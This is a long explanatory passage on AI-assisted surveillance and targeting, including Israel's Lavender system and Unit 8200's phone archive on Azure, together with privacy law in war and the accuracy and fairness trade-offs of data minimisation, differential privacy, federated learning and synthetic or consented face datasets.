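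According to the officers, the army knew that Lavender had wrongly marked about 10% of the people on its list. This figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war. It is the share of flagged people who were not militants, whereas the false positive rate is the share of non-militants who were flagged. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people marked is 3,700, or about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A system could therefore have a false positive rate below 0.2% and still put thousands of civilians on a list of targets. If the check covered 300 names, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 because of sampling error alone.

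The number also depends on who counts as a militant. Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, recounts testimony that the army loosened its criteria for a "Hamas operative", and that police and civil defence workers were among those identified. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose criteria, they would have counted a policeman as a correct result. This is again a problem of wrong labels, which more data on the policeman would not reveal.

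The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, since a database can store scores and officers can treat the people with the highest scores as a list of targets. The two accounts mainly conflict over whether anyone checked the names properly.

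Unit 8200's presentation and Sariel's book confirm that the unit had developed, or at least described, tools that score people from surveillance data. Human Rights Watch infers that the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Andersin describes Lavender as supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, so even the type of model is uncertain. The claims about the error rate and the 20-second check come from anonymous testimony. Six officers' accounts are serious evidence, but they do not show how typical their experience was. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used its tools, or what other intelligence it combined them with, so nobody outside the army can count the deaths that wrong scores caused.

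Face recognition added another possible source of mistakes. In November 2023, UN staff reported that displaced people at a checkpoint had to show identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. Whistleblowers said the system wrongly identified civilians as wanted militants, and that soldiers then arrested and interrogated them. As in Kenya's refugee database, even a correct match only establishes who someone is, so it can't show whether that person is a fighter.

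### Recording a population's phone calls

In August 2025, Davies and Abraham reported in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The arrangement followed a meeting in late 2021 between Sariel and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The unit had found that the army's servers could not handle the calls of about 3 million people in the West Bank and 2.3 million in Gaza, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud to store 'a million calls'*.

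Before the unit used the cloud, it stored the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. If that meant 50,000 people, it was about 1% of the population. The unit usually kept recordings for a month but could keep them longer. With such an archive, an officer who becomes interested in someone today can listen to what that person said three weeks ago, before anyone suspected them. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

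Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August article, it hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

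Microsoft's investigators examined only the company's own business records, such as accounts and emails. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers not to look at their content. The findings therefore corroborate the storage and the use of AI, but not what the recordings contained or whether they led to any air strike. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments made it harder to discover that a customer was recording millions of other people.

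In May 2026, EFF, an American digital rights organisation, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. The company finished the inquiry in June. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review* reports that the factual findings had not changed and that employees would get more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously. Microsoft also promised to improve its checks before signing national security contracts and to review how it handles security clearances in some countries (The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026)).

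Such checks can make a company more careful about what it sells, but they do not require an army to delete recordings it already has. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article.

### Whether better information spares civilians

Many military lawyers and officials argue that good surveillance protects civilians. A commander who knows which flat a fighter lives in can use a small bomb on that flat, or wait until he leaves, while one who knows only the street may destroy all of it. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, made this argument for drones in 2012. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts combine intelligence into a much more accurate picture of a target, but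 it found no sign of a process for correcting Lavender while the army was using it.

The argument assumes that the army would attack anyway and uses the information to attack more carefully. If it uses the information to attack more often, civilians can be worse off even as accuracy improves. Suppose an army finds 50 targets a year and is wrong about 20% of them, so it attacks 10 civilians by mistake. A new system halves the error rate to 10% but produces 5,000 targets a year, so the army now attacks 500 civilians by mistake. Israeli officers have said publicly that their digital tools produce as many targets in days as they used to find in a year. Sylvia (2025) concludes from the available evidence that the Israeli army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it, but notes that outsiders have not had access to the systems.

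Data collected to protect civilians can also mislead. In October 2023, the Israeli army tracked more than a million phones to see how many people had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza, and officers told journalists that the results affected which weapons they could use where. Suppose a block normally has 1,000 residents and 500 active phones, and the army now detects 50. An officer might conclude that 100 people remain. But if two-thirds of the phones still there have no power, the true number is 300. Human Rights Watch warns of this risk because Israel had cut the electricity supply and the fighting had damaged the phone network. It also found data, apparently from this system, that the army had published online by mistake. The population figures in the data matched a census about ten years old.

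Close surveillance does not always prevent targeting errors. On 29 August 2021, American drone operators followed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, through Kabul for about eight hours. They mistook his water containers for explosives and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Because of that bias, more hours of video would have given the operators more innocent behaviour to misinterpret.

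In 2022, the US Defense Department adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It set up a centre of expertise on protecting civilians, told commanders to learn more about the places where they fight, and provided for staff to challenge assumptions about a target before an attack. Most of this requires information about hospitals, water supplies and how people move around a city, and collecting it intrudes far less than recording individuals' calls. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department moved to close the centre and cut many related jobs, although an act of Congress required the centre to exist.

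On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible, and that they had relied on outdated information about the site, which used to be part of a neighbouring military base. US forces could have corrected that error with recent satellite pictures, without collecting anyone's phone records.

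### Accurate about what?

Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), objects to the word "accuracy". Military officials use it to mean that a weapon reliably hits what the operator aimed at, but listeners take it to mean that the operator aimed at the right person. A missile aimed at a wedding guest that lands within a metre of them is accurate only in the first sense. Better weapons cannot make up for a bad definition of a target. In counterterrorism, where fighters wear no uniform, armies increasingly define targets by behaviour and association.

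She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau identified 52 of them (1.6%) as high-profile targets, 190 as children and 534 as other civilians. It could classify the remaining 2,565 (77%) only as "other", which does not mean they were civilians. Nobody outside the government could calculate how accurate the strikes were, because there was no reliable record of who most of the dead were or why anyone had decided to kill them.

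Suchman raises the same question about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Staff labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, for its first training set. If one of the categories was a militant group's pickup truck, somebody had to decide what distinguished it from a farmer's, and the model would then apply that distinction thousands of times.

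Her conclusion that no technical solution exists goes further than the evidence, at least for some targets. Software can learn the shape of a tank, and a better camera will reduce mistakes in identifying one. The argument is much stronger for membership of an armed group, because that is defined by policy, and an army can widen the definition without outsiders noticing.

### Personal data in commercial AI models

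Armies can also draw on data that civilians gave to companies. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, connect people's everyday data to military targeting. Developers train these models on personal information copied from websites or bought from data brokers. An army, including an enemy's, can then adapt a model for surveillance or query it repeatedly to extract details it has memorised.

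They see no reliable way to remove the risk after training. A developer can try to make a model "unlearn" one person's record, but an attacker who compares the model before and after may be able to reconstruct the deleted record. They therefore want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets altogether, extending export controls on personal data to models trained on that data, and keeping military systems separate from commercial ones. They also suggest restricting the transfer of personal data to third parties for intelligence purposes, since American agencies can buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

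Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger case that personal data in commercial foundation models could help armies target people than that it already has. Their main examples of harm are Lavender and two related Israeli systems, which, as they acknowledge, are not foundation models and depend on the army's own surveillance. A general model can also help an army without containing any facts about the people being targeted, for example by translating intercepted calls. In March 2025, the *Guardian* and +972 reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Removing personal data from commercial training sets would not have prevented that.

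Suppliers can restrict military uses in their contracts, but the restrictions may not cover the people most at risk. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it would not have protected civilians in a country where American forces were fighting.

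### Privacy rights during a war

The law of war gives people few grounds to object to this surveillance. Neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Additional Protocols explicitly mention a right to privacy or data protection, and the ICRC's list of 161 customary rules hardly touches on either, according to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict*. Privacy International's *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* explains that the law of war protects property, but lawyers have not settled whether personal data count as property.

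Asaf Lubin, an American law professor, argues that the gap is smaller than it looks because people keep their human rights in wartime. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has joined, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The UN committee that interprets the covenant requires any interference to be necessary and proportional to its purpose. The International Court of Justice found in 2004 that the covenant applies to Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territory, but Israel disputes this finding.

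How much protection this gives during fighting is contested. The review *The rights to privacy and data protection* (2023) reports that Mary Ellen O'Connell, in a book Lubin edited with Russell Buchan, argues that international law protects personal data equally in war and peace. Human Rights Watch is more cautious. It says that what counts as "arbitrary" may change once fighting starts, because the law of war then takes priority. On that reading, an army might lawfully intercept many more calls during a battle than before it. But Unit 8200 began building its archive well before October 2023, and the peacetime standard of necessity would have applied to much of what it collected in Gaza before then.

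Andersin looks for limits within the law of war itself. Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids coercing protected civilians, in particular to obtain information from them. She argues that this could cover compulsory face scans of people fleeing through a checkpoint, who cannot turn back. The argument depends on whether a face counts as "information". A rule against coercion would also not cover phone calls, which an army can record without the callers noticing.

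Data protection may be more useful than privacy when an army collects data in secret. Argren treats them as separate but overlapping rights in *What militaries need to know about data protection*. An army might have good grounds for intercepting a call but none for keeping the recording for years or using it to train a model. It could set deletion dates and record why it labelled each person a fighter without revealing anything to its enemy. In peacetime, people can usually ask to see their data and correct mistakes, but an army will not tell a suspect the model's score for him. Someone else would have to check it, such as an inspector with a security clearance and the power to remove names from the target list.

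## Lower error rates with less personal data

An inspector can remove a name from a target list only after an army has collected the data that put it there. Engineers have also developed methods that apply earlier. Some reduce what an organisation collects, and others make the collected data harder to extract from a finished model. Several of these methods make the model less accurate, often mainly for the groups for whom it already made the most mistakes.

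### Stopping when the learning curve flattens

A city can use a learning curve to decide whether to ask more people for data. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for doing this during collection. The organisation first sets the smallest improvement that would justify collecting another record. It then collects a batch, retrains the model on samples of different sizes to redraw the curve, and stops collecting if the curve is flatter than that limit.

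The rule was tested on ratings of films and local businesses, where the model predicts how a user will rate something new. In one test, with 1,500 users, the rule was to stop collecting ratings once another 10,000 would lower the model's squared error by less than about 0.002. Someone who knew in advance how the error would fall as ratings were added would have stopped with 42% of the available ratings. The rule stopped at 41%, leaving more than half uncollected.

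The result depends on how the curve is fitted. Error is high and erratic when there is little data, then falls steadily, and finally hardly falls at all. Shanmugam and colleagues fit a separate curve to each phase. Data collection would have continued to 62% of the ratings under a single curve with no floor, and to 53% under the usual formula with a floor, αn^(−β) + δ. Both extend the steady fall of the middle phase too far and so overestimate the benefit of further data.

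By design, users lose almost no accuracy on average, but a small group could lose a lot. In the earlier example of a city with 1,000 minority members in its training set, adding 9,000 more would cut the minority's error by 2.2 percentage points. If the minority is 1% of the population, the overall error would fall by only about 0.02 points, so a rule based on overall error would probably end collection before the city gathered those records. The city could draw a separate curve for each group, but it would need group labels.

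An organisation can reduce the total further by requesting only the ratings the model is least certain about. Shanmugam and colleagues found that a few users then supplied most of the data. Those users also tended to get better recommendations, so some might have agreed to this had anyone asked them. A smaller training set can also expose the people who remain in it. Staab and colleagues warn that if engineers train for just as long on fewer records, the model processes each record more often and is more likely to memorise it.

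### Asking only for facts that could change the answer

The stopping rule limits the data a model learns from. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, limit what people have to disclose when an organisation uses the finished model to decide about them. In their example, a lender approves a loan if

job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0

where each fact is a score between −1 and 1. The lender already knows each applicant's job. An applicant with a job score of 1 will get the loan whatever the other answers are, because they can lower the total by 1 at most. She need not disclose anything else. An applicant with a job score of −0.9 might still succeed, so the lender asks for his location. If that score is 1, his total is −1.4, and even the highest possible income would raise it only to −0.9. The lender can refuse him without learning what he earns.

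For longer forms, the program next asks for the fact it predicts will settle the decision soonest. It stops when the remaining facts cannot change the decision, or when the chance that they would is below a limit the organisation has chosen. Tran and Fioretto tested this on six standard datasets. Simple weighted sums like the lender's lost no accuracy. With neural networks, people disclosed less than half their sensitive facts, and as little as a tenth on some datasets, at nearly the same accuracy.

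This greatly reduces how much people disclose, but it does not reduce errors. The program is designed to reproduce the answer the full set of facts would have given, even when that answer is wrong, so any error gap stays roughly the same. Active fairness also varies the number of questions, but does so to equalise error rates. People close to the lender's cut-off answer the most questions. If members of a minority are more often close to it, they will disclose more than others, a problem Tran and Fioretto leave to future research. They also assume that the records the model first learned from are public. In a hospital or a benefits office, those records would be private and complete.

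Leaving a fact out does not always keep it secret. If a form omits an applicant's sex but keeps her first name, her sex can usually be guessed. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that researchers had checked whether minimised datasets remained useful, but not whether they protected anyone. It tests them with two attacks, one that infers the missing facts from the remaining ones and another that matches the incomplete records to known people.

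### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people whose records an organisation has already collected. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set Z of models it might produce,

P[M(D) is in Z] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in Z] + δ

Here δ is a very small probability that the guarantee fails, and is unrelated to the floor of a learning curve. A smaller ε makes the guarantee stronger. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 5, a common choice in experiments, the limit is about 148 times. That is a weak mathematical guarantee, although real attacks usually achieve much less than the limit allows.

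For neural networks, engineers usually get this guarantee by changing how the model learns:

1. The computer draws a random batch of records and calculates, for each one, how the model would have to change to fit it better. This change is the record's gradient.
2. It shrinks every gradient that exceeds a fixed size down to that size, which is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random numbers to the sum, and changes the model by the result.

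Clipping limits how much one person can influence the model, and the random numbers hide most of the influence that remains.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, show why small groups lose the most accuracy. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit, so a batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s. In ordinary training, the model fits the 8s badly at first, and their gradients are about four times as large as those of the other digits, which partly makes up for their scarcity. Clipping removes this advantage by shrinking all the gradients to the same size. The random numbers can then outweigh the contribution of two or three examples, while the other digits have enough examples for the randomness to average out.

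Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Clipping alone or adding random numbers alone reduced recognition of the 8s to 93%. With both, the model recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. Training for longer did not help. Larger batches narrowed the gap between the two digits but weakened the privacy guarantee.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces as male or female on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. The lighter-skinned faces came from Diversity in Faces, a collection IBM had assembled to make face recognition fairer. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. In a test on tweets, accuracy fell most for people who wrote in African-American English.

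Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) argue in *How unfair is private learning?* that better engineering cannot remove all of this loss of accuracy. Suppose only one person in a training set belongs to a certain subgroup. Privacy requires the model to be almost the same without that person's record, but without it the model would have no information about the subgroup. In the paper's simple example, a private procedure reverses each recorded yes-or-no answer with a probability of 47.5%, then predicts the majority answer for each kind of person. This gives an ε of 0.1. The prediction for a kind of person who appears 6,000 times will almost always be right, because the reversals nearly cancel out. With only five appearances, it will be wrong about 45% of the time, little better than chance.

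They also prove more generally that, in populations with many tiny subgroups, a private model can be wrong about fewer than 2.5% of people overall while its error rate for the tiny subgroups is at least 50 percentage points higher. The proof assumes that the model makes no errors on the more common subgroups. It covers values of ε up to about 1.1, which means stronger privacy than most experiments use.

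How much accuracy a group loses under private training depends on more than its size. Sanyal and colleagues divided photographs of celebrities into small groups by two different sets of traits. The groups were similar in size, but private training seriously reduced accuracy for only one of the two sets. An organisation therefore has to test each group to find out how much accuracy it will lose.

Differential privacy can also increase the demand for data. Staab and colleagues point out that a privately trained model needs more records to reach the same accuracy. A hospital that wanted to train a model privately without making it less accurate for a minority might have to collect records from many more of that minority's members. In its usual form, the method assumes that people trust the organisation with their full records, because it limits only what others can learn from the finished model.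 People can instead randomise their own data before sending them, but this usually reduces accuracy much more.

### When equal error rates increase leakage

Making a model fairer can weaken its privacy. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* showed this for models that were forced to have similar error rates across groups. The privacy risk is that an attacker could work out whether someone was in the training set, which a random guess would get right 50% of the time. In the paper's law student data, the model did worst for students from the larger racial group who had failed the bar exam, because it predicted that nearly everybody would pass. These students made up 2.7% of the data.

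| Largest error gap allowed in training | Subgroup accuracy, training records | Subgroup accuracy, new records | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 43.4% | 10.8% | 71.1% |
| 10 percentage points | 49.7% | 10.9% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 54.3% | 11.8% | 81.8% |

The fairness requirement made the model 11 percentage points more accurate for the students in its training set, but only one point more accurate for new students like them. The model had mostly memorised individual students, which made it easier to attack and reduced the privacy of those in the training set.

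A different fairness method, which adjusts the answers of a finished model, had the opposite effect. On artificial data, it reduced the attacker's success against the worst-served subgroup from 64% to 55%. But it equalised error rates mainly by making the model worse for another subgroup, whose accuracy on new records fell from 85% to 48%. Leakage fell because the model no longer fitted anybody's record closely.

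### Whether newer methods have narrowed the cost

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made these drawbacks easier to manage but has not removed them. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether private training harms small groups only because engineers reuse settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for ordinary training. It used data about income, law exams, reoffending, employment, faces and digits. Choosing settings specifically for private training often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but did not reliably remove the unequal loss. Each extra training run also uses the private data again, so searching for good settings leaks some information.

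They also tested a method that scales all gradients down by the same factor instead of clipping only the large ones, which preserves the advantage of rare examples. Its performance depended on the settings, and they concluded that it may not be a robust solution. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a variant in which the clipping limit adapts during training but never falls below a minimum, so that it does not shrink the gradients of small groups to almost nothing. This method keeps the formal privacy guarantee, but somebody still has to choose the minimum.

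The evidence that fairness methods increase leakage has become more mixed. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six datasets and ran privacy attacks on each subgroup separately. Whether leakage rose depended on the model type, subgroup size and fairness method, so an organisation may be able to find a combination that narrows its error gap without exposing anyone further. Adding differential privacy reliably reduced leakage, but accuracy for some subgroups, often under-represented ones, fell almost to the level of guessing. An organisation that trains with differential privacy therefore needs to check both leakage and accuracy for each group.

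### Training without moving the data

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many phones or computers. A central server sends each participant a copy of the model, and each participant trains it on their own records and returns only the changes. The server averages these changes, updates the model and sends it out again. The hospitals that Tan and colleagues studied could in principle build a shared model this way without exchanging patient files.

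Staab and colleagues report that a server operator who inspects the changes can still sometimes reconstruct whole training examples from them. Engineers can encrypt the changes so that the server sees only their total, and add random numbers to protect the finished model, but then differential privacy again reduces accuracy more for some people than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov simulated federated learning with 80,000 Reddit users to predict the next word in a post. The private and ordinary versions had similar accuracy overall, but the private one relied more on very common words. It did worse for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and better for those with tiny vocabularies.

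Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) note in *Implementing Responsible AI* that accuracy can also fall without any added randomness if the participants' data differ greatly. Suppose one clinic treats mostly refugees and twenty others treat hardly any. In a plain average, the refugees' clinic supplies only one of the twenty-one changes to the model, and the others can outweigh what the model learned from it. But a clinic that would never have sent its files elsewhere may be willing to take part, which could give the model its only examples of such patients.

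Federated learning changes where personal data are stored but does not reduce how much is collected. A clinic still keeps every patient's history, and a phone that helps train a keyboard model still stores what its owner types. The method is also of little use for police face searches, because the police hold the reference database themselves.

### Synthetic faces

A company that needs faces for training can generate them. It trains an image generator on real photographs, then uses it to invent people and produce many pictures of each with different lighting, ages and expressions. In theory, the company can generate as many additional faces of West African women as it likes, instead of finding thousands more real women.

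Synthetic training sets have improved quickly. They are usually compared with CASIA-WebFace, for which researchers gathered about half a million photographs of some 10,000 real people from the web. In 2025, Haiyu Wu and colleagues reported in *Vec2Face+* that models trained on 4 million or 12 million generated images were more accurate on average than a model trained on CASIA-WebFace. They said no earlier synthetic set had achieved this. But CASIA-WebFace is old and small, and companies train on far larger collections of real faces.

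Although average performance improved, Wu and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic people were more biased than those trained on real people. Only one of the eleven synthetic sets they examined produced a model that did better than chance at telling twins apart. One likely reason for the bias is that a generator trained on few faces from a group will produce people from that group who look too much alike. The recognition model then doesn't learn the small differences it needs to tell real members of the group apart.

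Synthetic faces still depend on photographs of real people. An earlier version of the generator was trained on about a million photographs of 50,000 people, also from the web, which is roughly twice as many photographs as CASIA-WebFace contains. Once a generator exists, many companies can use its output without collecting more photographs, but the people in the original photographs did not agree to this. Staab and colleagues add that a generator trained on a small dataset is especially likely to memorise it. If the training data included only 50 members of a minority, some of the generated faces might closely resemble them.

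Microsoft researchers took a less intrusive approach in 2022 with DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-generated faces based on three-dimensional scans of about 500 people. Models trained only on these faces were clearly less accurate than models trained on web photographs. After further training on a set of real faces small enough for a company to reasonably obtain with consent, they reached accuracy comparable to that of models trained on millions of real photographs.

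### Faces given with consent

Sony AI collected faces with consent for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants knew what the pictures were for, received at least the local minimum wage, and can withdraw their pictures and keep the payment. They described their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces.

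The detailed labels can help explain errors as well as count them. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced part of the difference to those people's more varied hairstyles. A developer who knows this can look for pictures with more varied hairstyles rather than more pictures of women in general. But each label also reveals another fact about a volunteer whose face anyone with access to the dataset can see.

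FHIBE is a test set and is too small to train a face recognition model from scratch. Even for testing, it can reliably show only fairly large gaps in error rates between groups if each person counts once, because distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one would take more people in each group than FHIBE contains in total.

Collecting enough consented photographs to train a model would be expensive. If finding a participant, checking the consent and labelling the result cost $50 per photograph, 10,000 photographs would cost $500,000 and 4 million would cost $200 million. A large technology company could afford that, but a university could not. The right to withdraw would also be harder to honour once a model had been trained on the photographs. A cheaper compromise is to train mostly on drawn or generated faces, add a modest number of photographs taken with consent, and keep a separate consented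 set for testing.

### The power of whoever runs the system

Suppose CloudWalk had trained Zimbabwe's face recognition system entirely on synthetic faces. No Zimbabwean would have had to supply a photograph for training, and no attacker could have extracted one from the model. But the government could still have loaded its identity card photographs into the reference database and searched them for the faces of people at a demonstration. If the synthetic faces had made the model more accurate for darker skin, it would have identified more of the demonstrators.

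In military targeting, too, differential privacy could stop an outsider from learning whose phone calls an army had used to train a model, but the army would still have the calls and the model would still give every resident a score. Federated learning could even make such a system easier to build if it allowed agencies to train a model together when the law prevented them from sharing their files.

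Other measures do limit the operator. An aid agency that leaves each fingerprint on the refugee's own card has no database to search, and a police force that raises its match threshold gets fewer names to investigate. But the operator can usually reverse these choices without asking the people affected. British police chiefs went back to the lower threshold within a month, and an agency could start keeping copies of the fingerprints the next time people came to collect food.

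## Whether duties of accuracy and duties of privacy conflict

An aid agency that starts keeping copies of fingerprints will probably say it has no choice, because it must make sure that food reaches the right people. Hospitals, police forces and armies defend intrusive data collection in much the same way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever makes decisions about people must keep mistakes about them rare.
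2. For some groups, the decision-maker can do this only by collecting intrusive data about the group's members.
3. Those members have a claim against that intrusion.
4. The decision-maker will therefore breach either its duty of accuracy or its duty of privacy, so one of the two must yield.

The argument does not show which duty should take priority. An organisation that uses it to justify collecting data also assumes that its mistakes are worse than the intrusion. That may be true when the mistakes are wrongful arrests, but hardly when they are bad film recommendations.

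### Giving up the model

The duty of accuracy is often conditional. A police force that uses face recognition software must make sure it is accurate, but the force does not have to use it. South Wales Police could have avoided the breach in the Bridges case by leaving its cameras off. Similarly, an army that cannot verify a target can hold its fire. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, accepts that banning face recognition in policing would remove the conflict there.

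Some organisations cannot avoid deciding. Suppose a child protection office receives 1,000 reports of possible abuse a year, and in 100 of them the child is in real danger. The office has enough staff to investigate 300 families. If social workers choose the families by reading the reports, they miss 40 of the 100 children. If they use a model that draws on the office's own files, they miss 30. If the model could also use the parents' psychiatric and drug treatment records, they would miss 20.

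If the office stopped using the model, it would leave ten more children in danger than if it used the model with the files it already has. Ignoring a report also has consequences, because the child stays at home. Even without the model, the office must decide how to respond to each report, and its duty of accuracy applies to that decision.

Many public bodies would still have to do a task if they stopped using a model for it. Xiang describes how Florida used face recognition to check the identity of people applying for unemployment benefits. Applicants whom the software could not verify had to wait two to six hours for a video call. The state could have dropped the software, but it would still have had to check who was applying and pay those who were entitled. Whether dropping it would have wronged anyone depends on how accurate and how slow its replacement would have been.

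### Whether the data are necessary

Xiang considers the premise that accuracy requires intrusive data most plausible for computer vision. A simple model that uses a table of facts may need thousands of examples, but an image model can need millions, and Apple used over a billion images to train the system that unlocks its phones. Removing the names from a table gives people some protection, but a photograph of a face can identify someone without a name.

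Even image models can make errors for reasons other than a shortage of people in their training data. Some models that classify people as male or female are more likely to mistake a man for a woman if he is indoors, because their training sets contained too many pictures of women indoors and men outdoors. The developer needs a better balance of settings. For tables of records, Xiang says that data on more diverse people rarely solves the problem. American police have arrested Black people for drug crimes at higher rates than white people despite similar rates of offending, so more arrest records would repeat the distortion.

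A developer also needs data about only enough members of a group, not any particular member. If 2,000 volunteers are enough, everyone else keeps their privacy, and the volunteers have waived their claim against the intrusion. The argument that the duties conflict therefore works only where too few people would freely agree, or where those who agree differ too much from those who refuse.

The claim against intrusion may also be weaker when a model is being built than when it is in use. Xiang discusses a possible exception to privacy law for images used to train and test a model, since the aim then is not to identify the people in them. Strict consent rules would still apply to the images a system searches when it is in use. Under the exception, people could no longer refuse to help build a technology they oppose, which was a common complaint about IBM's Diversity in Faces. The exception would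 also fail if a company retrained its model on images captured in use.

None of this helps the child protection office, because it has to decide, its most accurate model needs private records, and the parents who endanger their children are the least likely to volunteer them. Reading the records would protect ten more children a year, but the office would have to open the medical files of 900 families whose children are safe. Some parents might avoid addiction treatment as a result, which could put other children at risk. The two duties do conflict here, and the office has to judge whether protecting the ten children justifies the intrusion.

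### Unseen and mis-seen

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein rejects the idea that Black people should want face recognition to work better on them. Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, asks who would benefit from software that reliably identifies Black people. By 2016, about half of American adults were in a face recognition database that police could search, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. If the software fails on Black faces, Hassein argues, Black people may gain a temporary advantage by being harder for the state to identify.

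Xiang replies that people who are "unseen" in the training data can still be "mis-seen" when police use the software. Black men, for example, have been wrongfully arrested after false matches.

Whether Hassein or Xiang is right about existing systems depends on the type of error. The advantage Hassein describes would have to come from false negatives, but in NIST's tests, and in the British test at the lower match thresholds, the wide gaps between groups were in false positives. Poor accuracy therefore did little to conceal Black people and brought them a lot of unwarranted suspicion, which supports Xiang.

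Hassein's essay suggests demanding that police be forbidden to use the technology, and Xiang also considers a ban reasonable. They differ over what to do if there is no ban. A more accurate system would misidentify fewer innocent people after a demonstration and correctly identify more of the demonstrators. Someone who thinks the police should not identify demonstrators at all would count each correct match as a harm too.

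Hassein says the same argument applies to many areas beyond face recognition. It is less convincing for software that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian, because a Black pedestrian benefits if the car detects her, whoever owns it. But developers often use the same large image collections for many purposes, so a person who gives a photograph to improve pedestrian detection may also be helping a surveillance company. Xiang sees two ways the law can deal with this. It can let each person consent to particular uses, although people rarely understand or negotiate the forms they sign. It can also prohibit unacceptable uses for everyone, which requires legislators to define those uses well.

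### A right against disproportionate error

Xiang proposes a legal right not to be mis-seen. In some places, privacy law treats capturing a face without consent as a wrong in itself, but a person whom a system misrecognises usually has to prove some further harm. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested over stolen watches after a facial recognition system misidentified him, sued for unlawful seizure and under Michigan's civil rights law.

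Smaller failures have no such remedy. Xiang imagines an office worker from a minority who is not recognised in the morning by her phone, the ticket gate or the café's payment system. A guard then doubts that she works in her building, and when she stays late, the lights go out because the sensors do not detect her. Few of these failures would support a lawsuit, but together they make her a second-class citizen. Xiang concedes that few products would fail one person so consistently.

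American product liability law would not much help a customer poorly served by a biased product, since it mainly covers injury and property damage. A product that works well for nearly everyone is also hard to describe as unreasonably dangerous. A single customer cannot tell whether a product is biased or simply bad. Xiang therefore suggests that government auditors should test the systems or that companies should have to publish enough information for people to sue.

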